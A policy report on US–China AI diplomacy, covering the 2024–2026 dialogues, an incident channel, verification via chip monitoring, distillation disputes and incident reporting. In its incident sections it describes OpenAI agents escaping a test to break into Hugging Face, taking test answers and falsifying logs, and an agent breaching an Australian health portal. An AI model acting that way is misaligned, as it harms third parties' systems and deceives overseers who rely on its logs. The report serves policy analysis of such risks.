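The plan for an emergency channel dates from November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed one, according to the Los Angeles Times. Biden and Xi authorised talks between their officials.

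The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. China chose its foreign ministry's North America department to lead, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator played supporting roles. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the overall relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

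*In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, by Keaten and Chan, reports that the Americans raised the misuse of AI by China and others, and that the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

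The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement or project. In August 2024 Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing, and the Chinese press release indicated that a second round would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). The second round did not take place under Biden. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem very interested. As of September 2026, the Geneva meeting was still the last official AI dialogue, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

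The talks lapsed because the US president changed, but they were already struggling. China's main complaint was about access to chips, which a meeting on AI safety was unlikely to resolve. The US–China naval forum has a similar problem with American surveillance flights. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that China was as unaware of the risks as it claimed. If he is right, the Chinese delegates' lack of interest was partly a bargaining position.

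### A promise about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI before Biden left office. When they met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

This promise would allow an AI system to sort satellite warnings or suggest options to a commander, as long as a person decided whether to launch. It is therefore narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in these systems unrealistic.

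The promise probably required little change from either government, since neither had announced a plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons. It also had no means of verification. Even so, Sullivan valued it as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

### The effect of Mythos

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, an AI model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. Shortly before President Trump's planned May visit to Beijing, a senior American official said the White House wanted to use the meeting to open a conversation about such a channel.

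The two governments may have had different fears. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should produce a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. China also had to consider that its main rival now had the model. But a criminal with such a model could attack hospitals, banks and power grids in either country, so the two governments had more of a common interest than they did in Geneva.

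On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed at their summit that month to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House had not yet formally announced the agreement, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

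Bessent expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026). In July the governments had still not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. One source told Quartz that China needed another month to decide which ministries to send, and that it wanted technical rather than political talks. The first round took place about four months after the summit.

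### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Export controls had taken up much of the conversation in Geneva.

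The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

Xi then made a three-day state visit to Washington. On 25 September, as the visit ended, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. China's State Council published nearly identical wording the next day. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

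The agreed wording is weaker than Bessent's proposal. A notification mechanism suggests each government would tell the other when something goes wrong, but governments can have a communication channel without promising to use it. France and Germany, by contrast, have had a binding duty since 1981 to report certain nuclear events to each other. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House also did not define "incident".

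Neither president offered to slow AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry had already dismissed American technology leaders' calls to pace development as "fear-mongering". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

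### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China objected, but the presidents' next meeting went ahead.

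Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the United States had not published its own account by the following day.

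On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting did not mention limits on military systems. Xi's general call for human control is consistent with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it.

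Bessent's statements leave the scope of the agreement unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These promises are very different. If a commander approves an operation and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, a person has been involved in the operation but not in each decision to strike.

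Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Requiring a person to approve every strike would slow those decisions, while requiring approval only for a whole operation might change little. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

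### How the two governments describe the dialogue

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Setting of the New York talks | The start of a dialogue on common goals and threats | A first AI dialogue within the economic and trade consultations |
| Date of the next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI under human control, with no mention of the military |

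The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", a term that AI researchers usually reserve for systems much more capable than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. But ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, and the Chinese one refers to AI throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

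The different names need not matter as long as officials on both sides know the terms mean the same thing. But they could matter if someone later argued that a malfunction in an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

Which part of China's government handles the dialogue may be more important. China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A fuller Chinese text in 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names He and Bessent as the two sides' leaders. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. The White House described the dialogue in its September statement but did not mention the trade consultations.

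This arrangement has some advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent have direct access to their presidents and already meet often. The New York meeting was the eighth round of their trade consultations. China can also raise its complaints about chips in the trade discussions, which may leave more time for safety in the AI discussions.

But if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could stop with them. The two countries have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, and in November China threatened to retaliate for the new chip restrictions. China has suspended talks because of other disputes before, as it did with the cyber working group in 2014 and the military talks in 2022. Trade officials would also need technical experts to judge whether, for example, a model had escaped its developer's control.

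### What the unofficial talks contributed

While the official dialogue lapsed, unofficial (Track Two) talks continued. One series, on AI and international security, has had at least 13 rounds. At the thirteenth, Chinese and American experts worked on a way to rank AI risks and compared what each side meant by "loss of control", according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. They also ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently.

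Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that years of these quiet talks had made the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons possible (KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*). He was well placed to know what the experts discussed, but less so to know why the two presidents acted on it. The presidents might have agreed to such an undemanding promise without the talks.

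There is better evidence that unofficial talks helped to restart military contacts. Sarah Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after China cut off those contacts in 2022. She said that officials tried out ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks in unofficial "Track Two" meetings, then took them into formal negotiations. At Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military talks. Beran worked inside the government and described how the ideas reached official talks, but she was about to become president of an organisation that runs Track Two meetings.

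The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published a consensus document from an October 2025 dialogue in which both delegations recognised that AI poses systemic risks no country can address alone. Seven months later, after the Beijing summit, a Tsinghua University scholar quoted by AI Safety in China recommended narrow cooperation, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. The governments agreed to a channel in September. But American officials were already discussing a channel before the summit, so it is hard to tell whether the experts gave governments the idea or supported an existing one.

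Unofficial (Track Two) talks have probably been more useful than official ones for developing a common vocabulary. In Geneva, the official delegations talked past each other about loss of control. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who attended several unofficial meetings in China in the summer of 2026, said that people there could speak more candidly because they did not need to reach a public consensus. She heard both sides express a sense of shared vulnerability.

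These talks still depend on governments. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said they could gain time and do preparatory work but could not replace leadership. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration had engaged less with the talks than earlier administrations had.

### What exists in December 2026

The dialogue has a leader on each side, but neither government has named who would run the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements also did not cover what would happen after an alert. By early December the governments had still not announced whether the channel was operating, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

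It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there. But neither government seems to have announced a separate session for officials or a date for the next one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The governments have not published a threshold for an alert. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two recent events that show why they need one. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An American official could not determine from the September announcement whether to inform China about either event.

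The official might not even learn of such an event in time. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

There is no public record of either country sending an alert. Either could have done so secretly, because a government might not want to disclose that one of its companies had lost control of a model.

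Talks between the two militaries are more established. Defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the maritime safety working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The Shanghai meeting went ahead two days after the United States announced new chip restrictions. Even so, the militaries have made slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree with each other.

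In their AI dialogue, the United States and China have agreed to exchange views and open a channel, but they have not yet announced any plan to investigate incidents together or make recommendations, as a full consultative body would.

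## How much of each other's AI conduct can the two governments see?

American and Chinese officials can test most AI models that the other country's companies release. They know much less about models that stay inside a company, and very little about how the other military uses AI. The table below lists conduct roughly from easiest to hardest to observe. Incidents abroad come last because the delay depends so much on the victim and the developer.

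| Conduct | Outside evidence | How late it comes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models and published papers | Anyone can test the model and read the paper | Days after release, but often months after the work | Papers leave out data, methods and failures |
| Data centres and chips | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records | Weeks to months | A building's size does not reveal what its chips are doing, and companies can rent chips abroad |
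| Training runs | Company statements, estimates from chips and power, intelligence | Usually after the model's release | Chips use electricity whether they are training a model or serving customers |
| Safety testing | Company reports, some outside testers | At release or later | The company chooses the tests and what to publish |
| Unreleased models used inside companies | Leaks, intelligence, an occasional accident | Months, or never | Silence may mean that there is no such model or that nobody has talked |
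| Military use | Contracts, exercises, intelligence | Years, or never | A strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it |
| Incidents that reach systems abroad | The victim's records, the developer's own review | Days to months | A company's accident can look like a state's attack |

A trained AI model is harder for another government to observe than pollution, fish catches or warships. Canadian scientists could measure the sulphur dioxide from American power plants that fell on Canadian lakes. Fishing boats that hid cod still had to land it at a dock, and a battleship spent years in a shipyard. A trained AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy in hours, without reducing any stock that an inspector might count. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, points out that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, while it is much harder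 to count algorithms or work out everything a given algorithm can do.

### What the chips can reveal

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, which makes chips the easiest part of AI development for another government to monitor. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. An inspecting state would need to confirm that a company's chips did the work it declared, and rule out undeclared work in known or secret data centres.

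Suppose power meters suggest that 10,000 chips ran for 100 days, or one million chip-days, and the company declares a single training run. Inspectors repeat parts of it on chips they trust and calculate that the whole run needed 700,000 chip-days. The other 300,000 might have gone into a secret model, or the company might have used its chips inefficiently. As with the estimates of unreported cod, the accused side could dispute the assumptions.

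Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of check: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The three that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose employees are loyal and can lie convincingly. A determined state could probably get around the three technical checks until engineers make substantial progress. Satellite images can only supplement these six methods.

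*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a much stricter proposal. The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor those above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

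Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They acknowledge that better algorithms could weaken it by letting developers get more capable models from the same amount of computing.

Even good chip monitoring would miss some important conduct. For example, OpenAI could have honestly declared the safety test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and passed every check on how it used its chips.

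### When an inspection reveals too much

Inspectors who can find a banned training run can also learn other things that their government could exploit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models one state that might secretly arm and another that tries to detect it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, but if the monitoring state learns too much, it may do better to break the deal and use what it knows. Sometimes no level of monitoring can both deter cheating and keep the monitoring state in the deal.

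In a simplified example, a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is 10(1 − p) − 20p, which is zero or less only if p is at least one third. If p starts at zero and each inspection adds 10 percentage points, the other state needs four inspections to remove the expected gain from cheating.

Now suppose that the deal is worth 6 to the inspecting state, and that each inspection gives it secrets worth 2, which it can exploit only by breaking the deal. Four inspections yield secrets worth 8, so the inspecting state would break the deal. The other state expects this and keeps the inspectors out. But if satellites and spies already provide a 20% chance of detection, two inspections are enough. These yield secrets worth only 4, so the deal can survive. It would also survive four inspections if each revealed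 half as much.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. This obstruction helped convince other governments that Iraq might have some. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. During the Cold War, most US–Soviet agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

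The most successful arms control agreement between the world wars limited only the largest warships. Coe and Vaynman write that governments could reliably check these limits through espionage. That seems too strong, since the United States missed most of Japan's violations, though a large ship was still easier to watch than a whole army.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy is probably worse for AI than for warships. An inspector with enough access to a data centre might be able to copy the model, along with the methods and data behind it, whereas a naval inspector could only learn a battleship's weaknesses. Each government would also worry that the other had tampered with the monitoring equipment. A refusal to admit inspectors would therefore be weak evidence that a government was hiding a forbidden project.

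Baker and colleagues hope to reduce the leak with devices that both sides have examined. These would compare a data centre's activity with the company's declaration without exposing the model. In the example, they would lower the value of the secrets each inspection reveals. But engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of them.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is hard to detect by watching the company that does it. The company whose model supplies the answers has better evidence because its servers receive the questions.

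Much of the American evidence came from companies. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might make in a few months. An investigator who looked at only a few accounts might notice nothing odd.

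Three US security agencies widened the accusation on 8 September to include Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that, according to the agencies, Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models. Defense One (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the companies hid partly by sending requests through resellers whose systems automatically obscure who the user is. The resellers make requests harder to trace, much as transport ships made Russian cod harder to trace.

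China's commerce ministry had already denied the charge in July. It argued that Chinese companies were releasing their models at nearly the same time as the leading American ones, and were ahead in some skills. This defence is weak because the agencies date the start of the distillation to late 2024, which left plenty of time to learn from earlier American models. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The foreign ministry dismissed the September accusation as a smear, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

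China would find it harder to prove a distillation complaint of its own. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so an American company can query a copy on its own computers without leaving a record in China. How much each government can learn about distillation therefore depends partly on how its companies distribute their models.

The two governments also disagree about what is wrong with distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that Washington treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but calls it theft when companies do it on an industrial scale through fake accounts or other evasion. American companies can investigate fake accounts, but they can't easily see whether the answers those accounts received were later used in training, just as investigators of cyber theft could not easily follow stolen files into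 Chinese companies.

The evidence about the Chinese government is even weaker. The agencies think it was "likely" aware of the distillation and, according to CyberScoop, tacitly encouraged it without directing it. So a Chinese official who denied knowing how many questions Moonshot had asked might be telling the truth.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an AI agent in its systems. It had recorded more than 17,000 attack events but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible.

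OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing its models' hacking skills with some of their usual restrictions removed. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of software, used it to reach the internet and took the test's answers from Hugging Face's database. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model used only internally. Outsiders thus learned about an unreleased model because it had broken into another company.

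OpenAI says its security team also noticed the activity. But The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that detection took about a week, based on timelines from OpenAI and independent investigators. The Record found that the two companies' early accounts differed on how the models got into Hugging Face.

These two companies could cooperate, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, its investigators might have traced a highly skilled attack to the United States and reasonably suspected an intelligence agency.

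The Australian breach took much longer to come to light. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that staff had asked to research medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It told the responsible agency on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox that staff did not check until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

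The news took 92 days to arrive. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, then took at least 29 more to send the email, and the Australian government took the last nine. A channel between governments could have shortened the last two stages but not the first.

The Tribune reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents reached outside systems. According to The Decoder, METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies and wants them to keep systematic records. A government that counted only disclosed incidents could wrongly conclude that a secretive company was careful.

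### What governments know about their own companies

The American government depends heavily on what its companies choose to share. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a June 2026 executive order that encourages developers to let agencies test the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the tests focus on hacking. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a pre-release review might well have missed it.

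CAISI, the US government's main centre for testing the most advanced AI models, has agreements with the leading companies but cannot compel them to take part. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models since 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks. Asia Society sees a similar problem in China, where several ministries have some responsibility for AI but none has both the expertise and the authority to assess the most advanced models.

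The United States had no federal law on reporting AI incidents as of September 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's framework for AI companies did not include a process for public reporting either. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House in June, would require some developers to report to the commerce secretary. According to Brown, a lawyer at Wiley Rein, a House subcommittee has also proposed the first programme of its kind for tracking AI incidents in the Defense Department.

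Some states have gone further. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or less if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Large developers must also, normally every three months, send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. Such a summary could mention a dangerous research model before anything went wrong, but only if the company had recognised the danger.

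Since November 2025, China's cyberspace regulator has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours, which is a much shorter deadline than California's. But the rules were written for damage to networks and data, and it is unclear whether a company would have to report that its AI agent had broken into a computer abroad. China does not appear to have a separate public rule for incidents involving advanced AI.

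*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries and considers how to combine compulsory reports above a threshold with voluntary channels and reports of near misses. The Hugging Face attack shows why California's threshold alone is not enough. The attack physically harmed nobody, but another government would want to hear about such an event.

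### Which tasks need verification

The two governments do not need verification to agree on what counts as an incident, exchange contact details or compare published methods for testing models. An unverified warning can also be useful if the recipient can easily check its content. For example, if American officials told China that an AI agent had exploited a flaw in a widely used program, Chinese engineers could examine the program themselves without having to believe the American account of how the agent escaped.

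A government's admission that one of its own companies caused an incident is fairly credible too, because it has little reason to invent one. It might understate the damage, but the victim could compare the notice with its own records. The larger obstacle is that a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. No American official could have warned Australia in June, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

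If the two governments agreed to limit what either country may do, each would want evidence that the other was complying. A government that stopped a large training run while its rival secretly continued could fall behind. Chip monitoring might eventually provide evidence that the rival had stopped too. To confirm that a company had tested an unreleased model properly, outsiders would need some access to the model or to a trusted device that could run the tests.

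A promise to keep people involved in military decisions would be even harder to check. Methods for monitoring thousands of chips would not reveal who approved a drone strike, since the drone's software may run on very few chips. Military suppliers are also hard to separate from civilian ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied Chinese defence suppliers and found that the boundary between civilian and military technology is blurring.

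A government would also want to check a claim that an attack on its systems was an accident, because a state that had ordered the attack would probably make the same claim. The developer's records would be the natural place to look, but the developer could alter them. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had already falsified some of the logs.

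## What could a standing US–China AI forum do, and would it work?

Researchers and former officials have proposed at least six designs for such a forum. The designs range from a channel for voluntary warnings to talks on slowing the most advanced AI. Their supporters disagree about whether the two governments should bargain at all.

### From a warning channel to a slowdown

Godek and Elmgren's proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue comes closest to a full consultative body. Officials would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, regularly share information about them, set up notification procedures, and jointly review serious incidents. Each government would appoint a representative to a coordinating group, and subgroups would bring in technical officials, companies, and civilian and military cybersecurity specialists. Godek and Elmgren adapt the structure of the US–China maritime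 consultations and would introduce the parts in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI problems in the physical world, such as a collision with an autonomous drone.

In a narrower plan from the same think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, with three tiers that determine when and how each side uses it. Staff would exchange technical facts about an incident but not discuss who was to blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. They would also send routine messages in quiet periods to keep the channel working. The US State Department could run the American end with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with the cyberspace regulator.

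Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as one that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face break-in might not qualify. The threshold is one of many choices in designing a reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven, including who sends and receives reports, whether near misses count, and what happens after a report. The two governments have made few of these choices in public.

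In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two governments should exchange practices without bargaining. American officials might describe a test for models that help people make biological weapons, and China could adopt it if it seemed useful. Neither would adopt a test only because the other had promised to. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China's open-source models off the agenda. They cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. In their view, Biden and Xi each already favoured such control and negotiated only when and how to announce it.

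Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, has suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines covering AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, think this is too ambitious for the next phase.

Chris McGuire, who worked on US–China AI policy in the Biden administration, wants the talks to lead to some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, but does not expect Beijing to negotiate in good faith unless the United States also applies maximum pressure through export controls.

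The most ambitious proposal is the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development. The think tank recommended an "AI red phone", a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The two governments have since agreed to something like the red phone, but not to pacing.

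R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but warns against binding commitments of any kind. It also warns that finance ministries might negotiate formal frameworks to have something to announce at a summit.

### What the two sides could discuss

To find common ground, McGlynn, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared 44 US and Chinese policy and corporate documents in their original languages, using an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. They sorted 430 quotations by the risks and governance approaches they described, and rated how much the two countries overlapped on each. Overlap was strong or moderate on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems, the need to consult many kinds of stakeholder, and using AI to improve safety.

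This is a good way to find topics that neither side would reject at once. But governments can use the same words for different aims. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI, which could mean protecting users or protecting China's technology from foreign threats. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) also found disagreement over the role of bodies such as the United Nations.

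Officials could build their definitions on existing work. Brookings reports that participants in unofficial talks decided they needed a glossary of AI terms to understand each other precisely. According to Asia Society, a Chinese standards committee issued a framework in September 2025 that grades AI risks and covers loss of control as well as chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. American officials could compare its categories with their own.

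Kimmel asked two small groups to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible and how valuable official talks on each of twelve topics would be. The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and the second was six people who worked on AI safety or in unofficial talks. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so the ratings can't represent experts in general, let alone Chinese officials.

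When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. Asia Society also thinks that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest to start with, because neither government wants third parties to have such weapons. It considers hacking much more sensitive, partly because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. That is a problem for an incident channel, because the best-documented AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins to computer systems. The channel would therefore most likely handle one of the subjects on which the two governments trust each other least.

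Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave. Bessent expects the official dialogue to cover testing, so the talks may begin there.

### A hospital network goes down

Suppose the patient records and drug-dispensing systems of a Chinese hospital network stop working, and its hospitals have to divert ambulances and postpone operations. The network's engineers suspect an AI agent, because commands are arriving faster than a person could type them and the attacker changes its methods each time they block it. The commands come through rented servers in the United States.

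The engineers know what has stopped working and where the commands come from, but they cannot tell which of several explanations is right. An American company's agent may have escaped from a test. A criminal may be running a model that anyone can download, perhaps a Chinese one. Or an American intelligence agency may be attacking China.

Under China's four-hour reporting rule, the cyberspace regulator should know about the attack by six o'clock. The process could already fail here if the hospital's managers mistake it for ordinary ransomware or are too embarrassed to report it.

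The regulator then has to decide whether to tell the United States. Under Elmgren and Koh's plan, it could contact American technical staff without first going through political leaders. But China's security services may suspect an American operation and object to revealing what they have found. The plan also excludes clearly adversarial incidents that a government has attributed to a state, and at this stage nobody knows whether this is one. The two governments would therefore need to accept reports of incidents of unknown origin and move an incident to another channel only if evidence pointed to a state.

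A useful message would give the time of the attack, the systems affected and the server addresses. In it, the regulator would ask the United States to find out who rented the servers and to stop the agent, without accusing anyone or describing the hospital's remaining weaknesses. If the two sides had agreed on a bilingual template in advance, the regulator could send the message within minutes.

An emergency call to Washington helps only if someone there answers it, and China and the United States have a poor record of answering each other. Fortune (2023) quotes Kristen Gunness, a former Pentagon adviser, on an American call to China in March 2009, when Chinese ships had surrounded a US surveillance vessel. No one picked up, and officials spoke only about 24 hours later, which would be too long for a hospital to wait.

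The American duty officer will know nothing about the agent at first. The cloud company knows who rented the servers, AI developers have records of what their agents did, and intelligence agencies know whether they are running an operation. CAISI can ask the developers to search their records, but its agreements with them are voluntary. The intelligence agencies may not tell the duty officer anything.

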